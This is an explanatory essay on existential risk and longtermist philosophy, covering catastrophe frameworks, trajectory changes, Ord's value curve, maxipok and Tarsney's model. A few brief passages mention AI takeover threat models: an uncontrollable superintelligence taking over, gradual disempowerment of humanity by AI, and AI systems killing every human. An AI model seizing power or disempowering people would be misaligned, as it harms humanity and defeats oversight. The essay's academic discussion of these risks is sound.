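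One trigger can start crises in several systems, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in energy and food. Crises can also reinforce each other. For example, a pandemic can overwhelm hospitals, which then makes the pandemic worse. An analyst who studied the two separately would underestimate both. Lawrence and colleagues do not claim that a polycrisis has to be existential, or even kill a large share of humanity.

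### Breaking a catastrophe into parts

The 2018 paper by Avin and colleagues breaks each catastrophe into three parts: the critical systems it damages, the way it spreads around the world, and the failures that stop people from preventing or limiting it. *What could go wrong?*, a review of published lists of catastrophes, gives the categories within each part. The critical systems range from physical and biogeochemical ones, through cells and whole organisms, to ecosystems and technological societies. Harm may spread through a cause that is naturally global in scale, through networks that people have built, or through something that copies itself. Prevention can fail among individuals, in relations between people, within institutions, or at a level beyond any institution.

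In this scheme, a large volcanic eruption and a natural pandemic differ in how they spread. The eruption throws up particles that block sunlight and circulate through the atmosphere without human help. A virus copies itself and travels through networks that people have built, such as airlines. Closing airports could slow the virus but would not affect the volcanic particles.

Avin and colleagues apply the scheme to eight scenarios, including an asteroid impact, nuclear war and the sudden end of geoengineering. According to the review, the comparison shows that many of these catastrophes threaten the food system. A government that knew how to feed people without normal harvests would therefore be better prepared for several of them, even if it could not predict which would happen.

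In a 2020 paper on defence in depth against human extinction, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide a catastrophe into three stages. Something has to start doing damage (the origin), grow into a global catastrophe (the scaling), and reach everyone (the endgame). The corresponding defences are prevention, response and resilience. For an engineered virus, prevention might mean secure laboratories, response would include quarantine and vaccines, and resilience might depend on isolated communities that could survive on their own.

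The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that each defence fails. As an illustration, suppose that over some period there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered virus escapes. If it does, there is a 5 per cent chance that it becomes a global catastrophe, and if that happens, a 2 per cent chance that it kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

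or 1 in 10,000. Halving any one of the three factors halves the result.

A reduction of one percentage point, however, lowers the risk most when it is made to the smallest factor. Cutting the last factor from 2 to 1 per cent halves the risk, while cutting the first from 10 to 9 per cent reduces it by only a tenth. This calculation does not show which reduction would cost less. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three defences. Prevention also saves people who would die in a global catastrophe that did not cause extinction, a benefit that the product of the three factors leaves out.

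The probabilities can be multiplied only if each is conditional on the earlier stages. The 2 per cent must be the chance of extinction from viruses that have already escaped and overcome the response, which are likely to be worse than average. Someone who releases a virus on purpose may design it to defeat several defences at once.

The defences can also fail together because they depend on the same institutions. Suppose the three factors average 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, but the world spends half its time in good conditions and half in bad ones. In good conditions the factors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.004. In bad conditions, perhaps during a great war, they are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.036. The chance of extinction is then less than one in a million in good conditions and about 5.8 in 10,000 in bad ones. The overall chance is about 2.9 in 10,000, nearly three times the product of the three averages.

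Some catastrophes also skip a stage. A sufficiently large asteroid does global damage on impact, with no chance of containment, so the second factor is 1. Because the endgame in this scheme is extinction, anyone using it to study crunches would have to replace the last factor with the chance that survivors never recover.

### Risk factors and second catastrophes

A war that weakens all three defences increases the chance of extinction even if the war itself could not kill everyone. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls anything that increases existential risk in this way an existential risk factor. He takes the idea from public health, where smoking and poor diet are risk factors for many diseases.

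Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He measures a risk factor by comparing the total existential risk with what it would be if the factor were at its lowest possible level. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight one another. He puts the total at about one in six, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than he attributes to most individual hazards he considers.

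These contributions can overlap. If a war led one side to release an engineered virus that killed everyone, preventing either the war or the virus would have prevented the extinction. The same possible catastrophe therefore counts towards both, so the contributions of all the factors can add up to more than the total risk.

One catastrophe can be a risk factor for the next. Wisner and colleagues observe that repeated disasters destroy the savings, tools and animals that poor families need in order to recover, which leaves them more vulnerable each time. Something similar could happen to humanity. In a 2025 review reported in *What could go wrong?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that most single catastrophes would be unlikely to cause extinction because some people would be in places that escaped the worst. Even if a supervolcano cooled the Earth, Australia might remain fairly habitable. He is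 more worried about failures that spread through critical systems, such as power and food supply, and leave people less able to withstand another catastrophe.

The speed of recovery then matters a great deal. If there were a 1 per cent chance of a second global catastrophe every year, the chance of one striking would be about 10 per cent during a ten-year recovery and about 63 per cent during a hundred-year recovery.

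This calculation assumes the two catastrophes are independent, but the first may cause the second. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra analysed such a case, which they called a double catastrophe, in a 2013 paper. In their scenario, people spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to offset global warming. The particles soon fall out, so people must keep replacing them. Then a pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster causes society to collapse, and the spraying stops. Temperatures rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without the spraying. The warming harms people already struggling to survive, and Baum and his colleagues think that in the worst case humanity could die out.

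In normal times the danger of stopping would be a strong reason to continue the scheme, but this only partly protects against interruption, because a collapsed society could not continue. That risk alone does not settle whether to start, since unchecked warming could also cause a global catastrophe. Baum and his colleagues say the decision depends on which catastrophe is more likely.

### Catastrophe without a decisive event

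In a double catastrophe, each disaster would still be obvious to the people living through it. Liu and colleagues suggest that humanity's prospects could also decline through many small changes, such as overfishing, deforestation and growing distrust of public authorities. No single change need cross Greaves's threshold for an existential catastrophe, even if the total loss does.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive existential risks from AI, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms from AI interact and gradually weaken economic and political structures until an event that a healthier society would have survived triggers an irreversible collapse. In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that may not need such a trigger. They argue that governments and economies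 serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems replace people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power.

The main reply to such arguments is that sudden catastrophes deserve priority because slow harms leave time to respond. People can measure the damage, try remedies and correct their mistakes, as they do with ordinary risks. Chemicals were thinning the ozone layer for years before scientists understood the danger, but governments still had time to agree in 1987 to phase them out.

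Lawrence and colleagues give one reason the extra time may not help. A harmful practice can keep bringing benefits, which give people little reason to change, until it crosses a threshold. After that, the damage is irreversible and any learning comes too late. In their ball-and-basin picture, the basin may have been getting shallower for decades while the ball hardly moved.

Past disasters also show that people often fail to use the time they have. Wisner and colleagues estimate that slow-onset disasters, mainly droughts and famines, killed 70 million people between 1900 and 1999, while floods, earthquakes, storms and other rapid disasters killed 10.7 million. The 70 million includes their correction for deaths that governments did not report, but even the official total of about 18 million is higher than the total for rapid disasters. In China, the famine of 1958–61 killed at least 13 million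 people and perhaps more than 30 million, and the government denied it for over twenty years.

These totals count only the failures. A drought that a government dealt with in time adds no deaths to them, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people respond successfully to slow harms. They do show that a response requires more than time, because someone with the power to act also has to learn of the harm and be willing to act on it. The reply is therefore weakest for slow harms that damage the ability to respond, for instance by destroying trust between governments or allowing rulers to suppress bad news.

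## Trajectory changes

A badly designed institution might leave every later generation slightly worse off without coming close to an existential catastrophe. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed a concept, trajectory change, that covers both this kind of harm and existential catastrophes. He used "the world's development trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future will unfold, including how rich and happy people are at different times, what technologies they have, and how well things are going overall. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Trajectory change* quotes his suggestion that we picture the trajectory as a collection of graphs, each showing one of these variables over time. A trajectory change is a lasting change to these graphs.

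Under this definition, preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, and the destruction of a much-loved species of dolphin is a much smaller one. Beckstead also imagined a constitution that favours some people over others and that only a large supermajority can amend. If the supermajority never forms, the future will always be somewhat worse than it could have been. This loss may not be drastic enough to count as existential.

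Beckstead distinguished trajectory changes from proximate benefits and from speeding up development. Saving a child's life has proximate benefits for the child and the family, and it may speed up development very slightly if the child grows up to contribute to the economy. Neither effect has to change where the world is heading. For example, if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, and the world would still have ended up with electric light.

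### Narrower definitions

Some writers use "trajectory change" only for changes that improve the long-term future other than by preventing existential catastrophe. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill instead separates ensuring that civilisation survives from improving its trajectory, which means raising the average value of the future rather than making it longer.

Beckstead and MacAskill both count preventing a permanent world dictatorship as a trajectory change. The narrower usage excludes this, because such a dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe. Only Beckstead counts preventing extinction as a trajectory change.

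In the narrower sense, a trajectory change must have extremely long-lasting effects, must matter morally, and must not be something that would have happened a little later anyway.

India's caste system is a possible historical example of a trajectory change. Nearly everyone in India belongs to a group whose members traditionally married one another and did a particular kind of work. The geneticist David Reich reports that the genetic differences between neighbouring groups in the same village are typically two to three times as large as those between northern and southern Europeans. The groups must have married almost entirely among themselves for thousands of years to stay so distinct. The system also seems to matter morally, since people in the lower castes have lived in poverty and faced contempt in recent, well-documented history. There is less evidence about how others treated them in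 ancient times, partly because few texts survive for long in the Indian climate.

The hardest condition to establish is that history could have gone differently. Indo-European conquerors seem to have set up weaker class systems in ancient Persia, Greece and Rome, and none lasted as long as India's caste system. That suggests conquest alone did not make caste inevitable. But something about ancient Indian politics may have made it inevitable, or the system may have formed so gradually that people never had an easy chance to prevent it.

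In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord suggests calling a temporary change "lasting" if it continues for at least a tenth of humanity's future, though he admits that any precise cut-off is arbitrary. If humanity survives for another million years, about the typical lifespan of a species, such a change would have to last 100,000 years. No human institution is anywhere near that old, so historical examples can show how practices persist but cannot confirm that anything people do will last that long.

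### Significance, persistence and contingency

The three conditions require yes-or-no answers, but each is a matter of degree. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn them into quantities. They consider some feature of the world, which could be anything from a headache to the existence of civilisation. Its significance is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence is how long it lasts. Its contingency is the extent to which its value depends on a particular decision or event. MacAskill and colleagues measure this by the share of the feature's duration that the event is responsible for. The value of the event is then

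significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the abolition of slavery makes the world better by 2 units of value a year for 1,000 years, and that without the abolitionists' campaign it would have come 100 years later. The campaign is then responsible for 100 of the 1,000 years without slavery, so contingency is 10 per cent and the campaign is worth 2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 200 units. If nothing else would ever have ended slavery, contingency would be 100 per cent and the campaign would be worth 2,000 units.

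People disagree about how contingent abolition was. If industrial economies were going to abandon slavery whatever anyone believed about it, the campaign mainly affected when slavery ended. But if abolition depended on an unusual moral and political movement, slavery might have continued into the present or beyond without it. People who agree completely about how bad slavery was can therefore still disagree greatly about how valuable the campaign was.

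Because the three quantities multiply, a feature can score highly on two and still matter little if the third is small. The QWERTY keyboard has lasted for well over a century and could easily have had a different layout, but the layout makes little difference to people's lives. Farming is very significant and has persisted for thousands of years, but it arose independently in several regions, so the first farmers probably only made it start earlier.

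Multiplying averages can be misleading when the quantities are related. A state of affairs may last a long time because societies tend to drift into it, and then it would probably have come about anyway. Suppose there is an even chance that a new custom lasts 1,000 years but was inevitable, and an even chance that it lasts 10 years but depended entirely on its founder. If its significance is 1 unit a year, the founder's expected contribution is half of 10, or 5 units. Multiplying the average persistence of 505 years by the average contingency of 50 per cent instead gives about 250 units.

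MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic and say that other methods may suit some decisions better. One simplification is that significance is an average, so it doesn't show whether a feature becomes more or less valuable over time, which would require a curve.

### Ord's value curve

Ord draws humanity's trajectory as a single curve. The horizontal axis is time, starting from the present, and the vertical axis is the value of humanity at each moment. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is the total happiness at that time minus the total suffering. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. In symbols,

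V = v̄ × τ

where V is the total value, τ is how long humanity's future lasts, and v̄ is the average height of the curve. If humanity lasts a million years and is on average ten times as valuable at each moment as it is now, its future is worth 100,000 centuries like the present one. Ord thinks it could be far longer and better than that.

The value of an action is the area between the curve with the action and the curve without it. The area counts as positive where the curve with the action is higher and negative where it is lower.

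The method requires a theory on which we can, at least roughly, assign value to particular times and add it up. Many theories meet this requirement, including the total view and some person-affecting views. A theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because the value of adding people in the next century would depend on how well off people are in every other century. The method also ignores any part of morality that does not concern value, such as rules that people must never break.

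Ord doesn't discount future benefits, though economists usually treat them as worth less the later they arrive. One standard reason for discounting money is that people in the future will be richer and so gain less from each extra dollar, but his curve already measures value rather than money. He also rejects discounting based on impatience. Experiments suggest that people care little about when benefits to others arrive, and he thinks there are strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live. To avoid infinite totals, he considers only futures of finite length.

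### Four idealised changes

Comparing areas is difficult because nobody knows the shape of the curve. Ord therefore studies four simple changes whose value depends on only a few of the curve's features. An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve horizontally, so that, for example, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed proportion.

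The table gives his results in simplified notation, where v(t) is the height of the original curve at time t, v(0) is its height now and v(τ) is its height at the end.

| Change | New curve | Value added if the end date stays fixed | Value added if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of d years | v(t + d) | about (v(τ) − v(0)) × d | about −v(0) × d |
| Speed-up by a factor s | v(s × t) | about (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/s) × τ |
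| Gain of g | v(t) + g | g × τ | Not applicable |
| Enhancement by a factor k | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × v̄ × τ | Not applicable |

Dividing the curve into three pieces gives the value of a one-year advancement. A is the coming year, B is everything from then until humanity's end date, and C is the year that would have followed if humanity had not ended. The original future consists of A and B. The advanced future skips A and, if the end date is fixed, consists of B and C. The difference is C minus A, which is roughly one year at the final level of value minus one year at the present level. B is in both futures, so its shape doesn't affect the difference.

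But if the end date also comes a year earlier, the advanced future consists of B alone, and humanity loses a year at its present level without gaining anything. A fixed end date might come from the Sun or a large asteroid, whereas an end caused by dangerous technology could come sooner if all technology develops faster. In this simple model, faster progress in all areas makes the future worse if it also brings the end closer by the same amount, unless the present level of value is negative and skipping a year of it is a benefit. Ord adds that the conclusion could change if skipping a year also meant skipping that year's risk of extinction.

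Gains and enhancements do not change when events happen. A small, permanent increase in everyone's quality of life would be a gain if the population stayed the same size. So would saving a species or a work of art, for someone who thinks its value is proportional to how long it lasts. Ord calls the opposite of a gain a loss, and Beckstead's dolphins are an example. Better moral values could be an enhancement if they led people to make better use of whatever resources they had at every later time. The opposite of an enhancement is a diminution.

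Contingency matters here too. A scientific discovery improves every later year, but it is not a permanent gain if somebody else would have made it ten years later. The agricultural revolution looks like a speed-up, but Ord thinks it was probably an advancement for the same reason. The industrial revolution is a less clear case. The changes most likely to be permanent gains include saving something irreplaceable and improving a society's values shortly before they become locked in.

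Real actions will usually combine these changes or produce something messier. Faster research, for example, may advance medicine by a year and weapons by two. Ord can represent some combinations by applying several formulas at once, but a single shift of the whole curve cannot capture a change in which some kinds of progress overtake others. An advancement may also be temporary, in which case its value depends on the height of the curve when it ends, so it does the most good if it ends at humanity's peak.

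### A worked example

Suppose the value of humanity starts at 0 and rises by 1 unit a year until a fixed end after 100 years. The curve is a straight line from 0 to 100 with an average height of 50, so the total value of the future is 5,000.

An advancement that brings humanity to every stage a year sooner raises the total by 100. A constant gain of 1 also adds 100, because moving this particular line one year to the left has the same effect as moving it up by 1. An enhancement of 1 per cent adds 50, and so does a speed-up of 1 per cent, to the nearest unit. If the end also comes a year sooner, the advancement instead reduces the total by 0.5.

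Reducing the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point adds 50 to the expected value of the future, which is 1 per cent of 5,000. Ord describes such reductions by how much they multiply the chance of survival. If that chance rises from 80 to 81 per cent, the multiplier is 81/80, and the expected value rises from 4,000 to 4,050. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, the other changes would be worth only 80 per cent of the figures above, because they matter only if humanity survives.

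The next table shows how these values change if the future lasts twice as long but rises to the same height, or lasts just as long but rises twice as high. The end date is fixed in each case.

| Change | Original future | Twice as long | Twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Gain of 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Speed-up of 1 per cent | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Enhancement of 1 per cent | 50 | 100 | 100 |
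| Extinction risk lower by one percentage point | 50 | 100 | 100 |

An advancement becomes more valuable if humanity reaches greater heights, but not if it simply lasts longer. The reverse is true of a gain. The other changes become more valuable in both cases, so they are more important if the future is likely to be both very long and very good, provided people can bring them about and the effects last.

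But the advantage of a speed-up depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose that value rises from 0 to 100 over the first century and then stays at 100. A 1 per cent speed-up brings humanity to this plateau about a year sooner, which adds about 50 units whether the future lasts 1,000 years or a million. The formula gives the same answer, because the average height gets closer to the final height as the plateau gets longer. If physical limits eventually stop progress, speed-ups are much more like advancements.

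The length of the future often matters less when comparing two changes whose value grows with it. To compare a gain with an enhancement, we only need to know what percentage each adds to the average height. In the original example, the average height is 50, so a gain of 1 is worth as much as an enhancement of 2 per cent.

These results assume that the future is good on average. If the average height of the curve is negative, multiplying every moment by 1.01 makes the future worse, and so does helping it continue. A gain, which raises the curve by a fixed amount, still makes the future better. This gives people who are unsure whether the future will be good a reason to prefer gains, which the comparison above misses because it uses only positive numbers.

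### Four classes of trajectory

Ord's formulas start from a default future, the one that would unfold without the action, but they do not specify what that future is likely to be. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes four broad classes of possible trajectories. Civilisation could stay much as it is (status quo), suffer serious harm from one or more disasters (catastrophe), undergo a radical technological breakthrough (technological transformation), or spread into space (astronomical). The classes overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to either a catastrophe or the settlement of space.

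Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo can last. The record of past mass extinctions suggests that something would end the present civilisation long before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Technology and society are also changing so quickly that a major transformation seems likely relatively soon. A constant status quo is therefore a poor default assumption for calculating the long-term value of an action, though it may seem the most cautious one.

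The catastrophe class includes extinction and disasters after which the survivors lose industry, or both industry and farming. Baum and colleagues tentatively consider farming much more likely to return than not, but judge permanent loss of industry about as likely as recovery. This is much gloomier than Rodriguez's headline estimate of at least a 97 per cent chance of recovery.

The industrial revolution may have been a historical accident, and survivors of a catastrophe might not have much time to repeat it. Over the past million years, warm periods of about 15,000 years have arrived roughly every 100,000 years, and farming may be possible only during some of them. There have been three in the last 300,000 years, and people developed farming only in the present one. If survivors did not return to farming before it ended, they might have to wait for another suitable period. Greenhouse gases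 already in the air could extend the current warm period by tens or even hundreds of thousands of years, though not necessarily in a climate that suits farming. Baum and colleagues drew their probability curves for farming by hand to emphasise how uncertain the curves are.

Baum and colleagues also leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled, because people with different values would measure different things. Population matters directly on a view that adds up everyone's welfare, but not on one that considers only average welfare. Someone who cares most about the worst off would want to see how unequal each future is. Including other animals could change the sign of the curve. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and they think the suffering on factory farms may plausibly outweigh all the good in the world today. Technology could reduce this suffering,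 for example by producing meat without animals. It could also push the curve further below zero, if a small group or an AI system used it to enslave everyone else.

In discussing technological transformation and space settlement, they compare two civilisations that double in size at regular intervals, one a fixed number of years behind the other. If growth continues for ever, the later one is always smaller. If there is a maximum size, it eventually catches up, and the delay no longer affects its size. But if growth stops on a fixed date, it never catches up. A delay of one doubling period leaves it half as large from that date onwards, which for someone who values size would be a permanent loss of 50 per cent.

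## Whether preventing existential catastrophe is enough

Anyone who wants to improve the long-term future has to divide their effort between preventing existential catastrophes and making smaller lasting changes. Bostrom's simple rule for this, which he called maxipok, is that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

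### The arithmetic behind maxipok

Bostrom's 2013 paper uses a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes that nobody settles space or creates minds in software. A millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸. Reducing existential risk by that amount therefore saves, in expectation,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

This is a hundred times as many as an action that saves a million people for certain.

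Thorstad quotes this calculation at the start of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts arguing that such estimates are inflated. Among other things, the calculation leaves out the risk of extinction in later centuries. The figure of 10¹⁶ corresponds to a billion people in every century for a billion years. If each century brought a 1 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would last only about 100 centuries on average. The expected number of future lives would then be about 10¹¹, and the same reduction in this century's risk would save about 1,000 lives.

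Even if the larger figure is right, it doesn't show that reducing existential risk matters more than making other lasting improvements, because a large future makes those more valuable too. If 10¹⁶ people will live, permanently raising the value of the future by a millionth of 1 per cent is also worth 10⁸ lives. To justify maxipok, we need a reason to think that such improvements are much harder to achieve than reductions in existential risk.

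Bostrom called the rule a rule of thumb at best, and said the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argue against maxipok. To state the rule precisely, they divide the value of an action into two parts. In a slightly altered notation, their formula is

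ΔEV(x) = [P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)]

Here x is the action and b is a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. ΔEV(x) is the expected value that the action adds to the baseline. P(x) is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if the person takes the action, and K(x) is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. P(b) and K(b) are the same quantities for the baseline. The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact.

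The formula assigns zero value to every future after an existential catastrophe, so it leaves out any benefit from making catastrophes less terrible, for instance by reducing the suffering under a permanent dictatorship.

MacAskill and Assadi also give an example in which following maxipok would do harm. In it, advanced biological weapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. Governments could cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0 by forming a strong world government. But this would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

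We can apply the formula to this example. If K(b) is 1 and we ignore other catastrophes, then P(b) is 0.99, P(x) is 1 and K(x) is 0.95. The value of forming the world government is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Following maxipok means choosing the world government because its existential impact is positive, but that choice makes the future worse overall. If the terrorists had more than a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the world government would be the better option.

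Maxipok can give a bad recommendation and still be a good rule of thumb, because it only has to do better than the other rules people might follow. It has some practical advantages. Rival governments might find it much easier to agree on avoiding human extinction than on which values should last. People who weigh a 1 per cent risk against a 5 per cent loss may also badly misjudge the size of the loss.

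MacAskill and Assadi argue against the more precise claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. Under this claim, for example, an action with 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

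### Dichotomy

The precise claim would follow, with a few modest assumptions, from what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. This is the view that possible futures form two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and that nothing people do can move the future outside them. If the differences within each cluster are also small, the only way to do much good is to make a future in the better cluster more likely.

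A permanent dictatorship seems to be a counterexample to Dichotomy, because its value could lie anywhere from extremely bad to extremely good, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

#### Convergence on good societies

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would eventually achieve something like 90 per cent, much as a planet's gravity pulls in objects that come close enough.

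MacAskill and Assadi reply that people may discover what is good without caring about it. A dictator might even avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Competition could push all societies in one direction, but future people would probably understand these pressures and could cooperate to resist them.

A more detailed argument for convergence is based on wealth. As people get richer, the benefit they get from spending on themselves falls quickly, while the satisfaction of doing good may fall slowly or not at all. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves and 0.01 × y from spending y on doing good. They spend the first 10,000 on themselves, because up to that point extra personal spending brings more satisfaction than doing good, and they spend everything else on doing good. A person with 10 million would therefore devote 99.9 per cent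 of it to good causes, despite caring about them only weakly.

This argument does not show what people would spend the money on. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their rivalry could use up any amount of wealth. Even people who sincerely want to do good may be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god.

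#### Bounded value

Dichotomy might also be true if there is a limit to how good the future can be and most surviving civilisations would get close to it. In a simple version of this view, value always rises with the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, but never exceeds some maximum.

MacAskill and Assadi find the idea of a limit intuitive. They imagine a society of a hundred billion happy people, with great freedom, little suffering and a flourishing natural world. Few people would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. A limit would also prevent tiny probabilities of enormous benefits from dominating every decision.

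But the limit would have to lie in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it yet high enough that the world isn't already close to it. If value depends on a total with an upper limit, the right choice today may also depend on how well ancient people or distant aliens have lived, which seems absurd. And if the universe already contains a very large population, humanity can affect only a short stretch of the curve relating value to that total. That stretch is almost straight, so people should act much as if there were no limit.

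Very bad futures pose a further problem. Ten times as many people in agony is plausibly about ten times as bad, so badness probably has no comparable limit. Futures could then vary continuously from worthless to appalling, and making a terrible one less terrible could be the best thing to do. MacAskill and Assadi add that if a single pleasant solar system had close to the maximum possible value, the worst use of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that outcome would make the expected value of human survival negative and so undermine maxipok.

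#### The best uses of resources

Perhaps the best use of matter and energy is so much better than any other use that a civilisation that misses it achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, for example, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. MacAskill and Assadi test the claim that the best uses produce, on average, at least about a thousand times as much value as the other worthwhile things future people are likely to do.

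The claim needs to be about likely uses of matter. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this doesn't show that worthless outcomes are likely, because people can deliberately produce rare arrangements, as they do when they build cars in factories.

Human experience gives mixed evidence about how good experiences could get. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible. However,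 human preferences may be a poor guide to what other minds could experience, since people did not evolve to be as happy as possible.

MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this claim. They think Dichotomy would be doubtful even if it were true.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Different groups may control different parts of the future. If only valorium matters and the groups that produce it control 30 per cent of the available resources, the future achieves about 30 per cent of its possible value. If those groups got a slightly larger share when people first settle space, the future would be slightly better, even though no existential catastrophe would have been prevented.

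This argument is simplest if there are only a few groups. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 equal groups, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of producing valorium. The share that produces it will almost certainly be between 28 and 32 per cent, so nearly all surviving futures will have about the same value. These futures resemble the upper cluster in Dichotomy, but Dichotomy also requires that nobody can change the cluster's value. Here, a change in moral ideas before the groups separated could raise every group's chance of producing valorium at once.

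MacAskill and Assadi also argue that nobody should be confident about how value is distributed across possible futures. If we think Dichotomy may be true but value may instead be spread evenly between the extremes, our overall expectations should include many intermediate futures.

There is an exception if the stakes are much higher under Dichotomy. If its best futures were a thousand times as good as the best futures on the other view, intermediate futures would seem almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi respond that philosophers don't agree on how to compare the stakes of different moral theories, and that the methods that support this exception give too much weight to extreme views.

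Suppose we are 1 per cent confident that the best uses of resources are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, 0.1 per cent confident that they are 100,000 times as good, and 0.01 per cent confident that they are 10 million times as good. These possibilities add 10, 100 and 1,000 to the expected ratio of the best uses' value to that of ordinary ones. If the pattern continues, each less likely possibility adds more than the last, and the expected ratio has no limit.

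### Whether other effects wash out

Maxipok might still be right without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Reforms, wars and dictatorships might matter greatly for a few centuries but make no difference to the far future.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this objection, taken literally, supports a different rule. If even the effects of a global dictatorship would eventually fade, people should maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. That rule would not favour work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because AI systems that killed every human would still be a civilisation of human origin.

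The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how influence fades. He compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Giving it to people in extreme poverty produces benefits equivalent to about 3,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on existential risk makes civilisation slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. In simplified notation, the value of the second option is

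p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value of every year after the first thousand, with t counting the years from then. Here p is the amount by which the money raises the chance of survival, and v(t) is the value per year of having a civilisation rather than none. The rate r is the expected number of events per year that cancel the effect of the money, so e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t. A later catastrophe could cancel the effect by destroying the civilisation the money saved. The effect could also be cancelled because another intelligent species would have taken humanity's place by then if humanity had died out.

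Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low value for p. He assumes that if everyone worked only on improving the chance of survival for a thousand years, they could raise it by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so v(t) eventually grows roughly with the cube of time. The table shows some of his results, with the value of the cash transfers set to 1.

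| Cancelling events per year (r) | Average wait for the first one | Value of spending on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 111,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million years | 158 million |

The two options are equally good when r is about 1 in 5,500. The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares reducing existential risk with providing vitamin A supplements, which it values at 10,000 years of healthy life, and puts the break-even value of r at about 1 in 7,400. Much of the value of reducing existential risk comes from people settling space. If people stayed on Earth and v(t) stayed constant, the integral would be roughly v/r, and with the draft's other figures, r would have to be below about 1 in 25 million for reducing existential risk to be the better option.

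Nobody knows r. Tarsney concludes that once we allow for a small chance that r is extremely low, spending on existential risk looks much better than the cash transfers, but that the case may then depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits.

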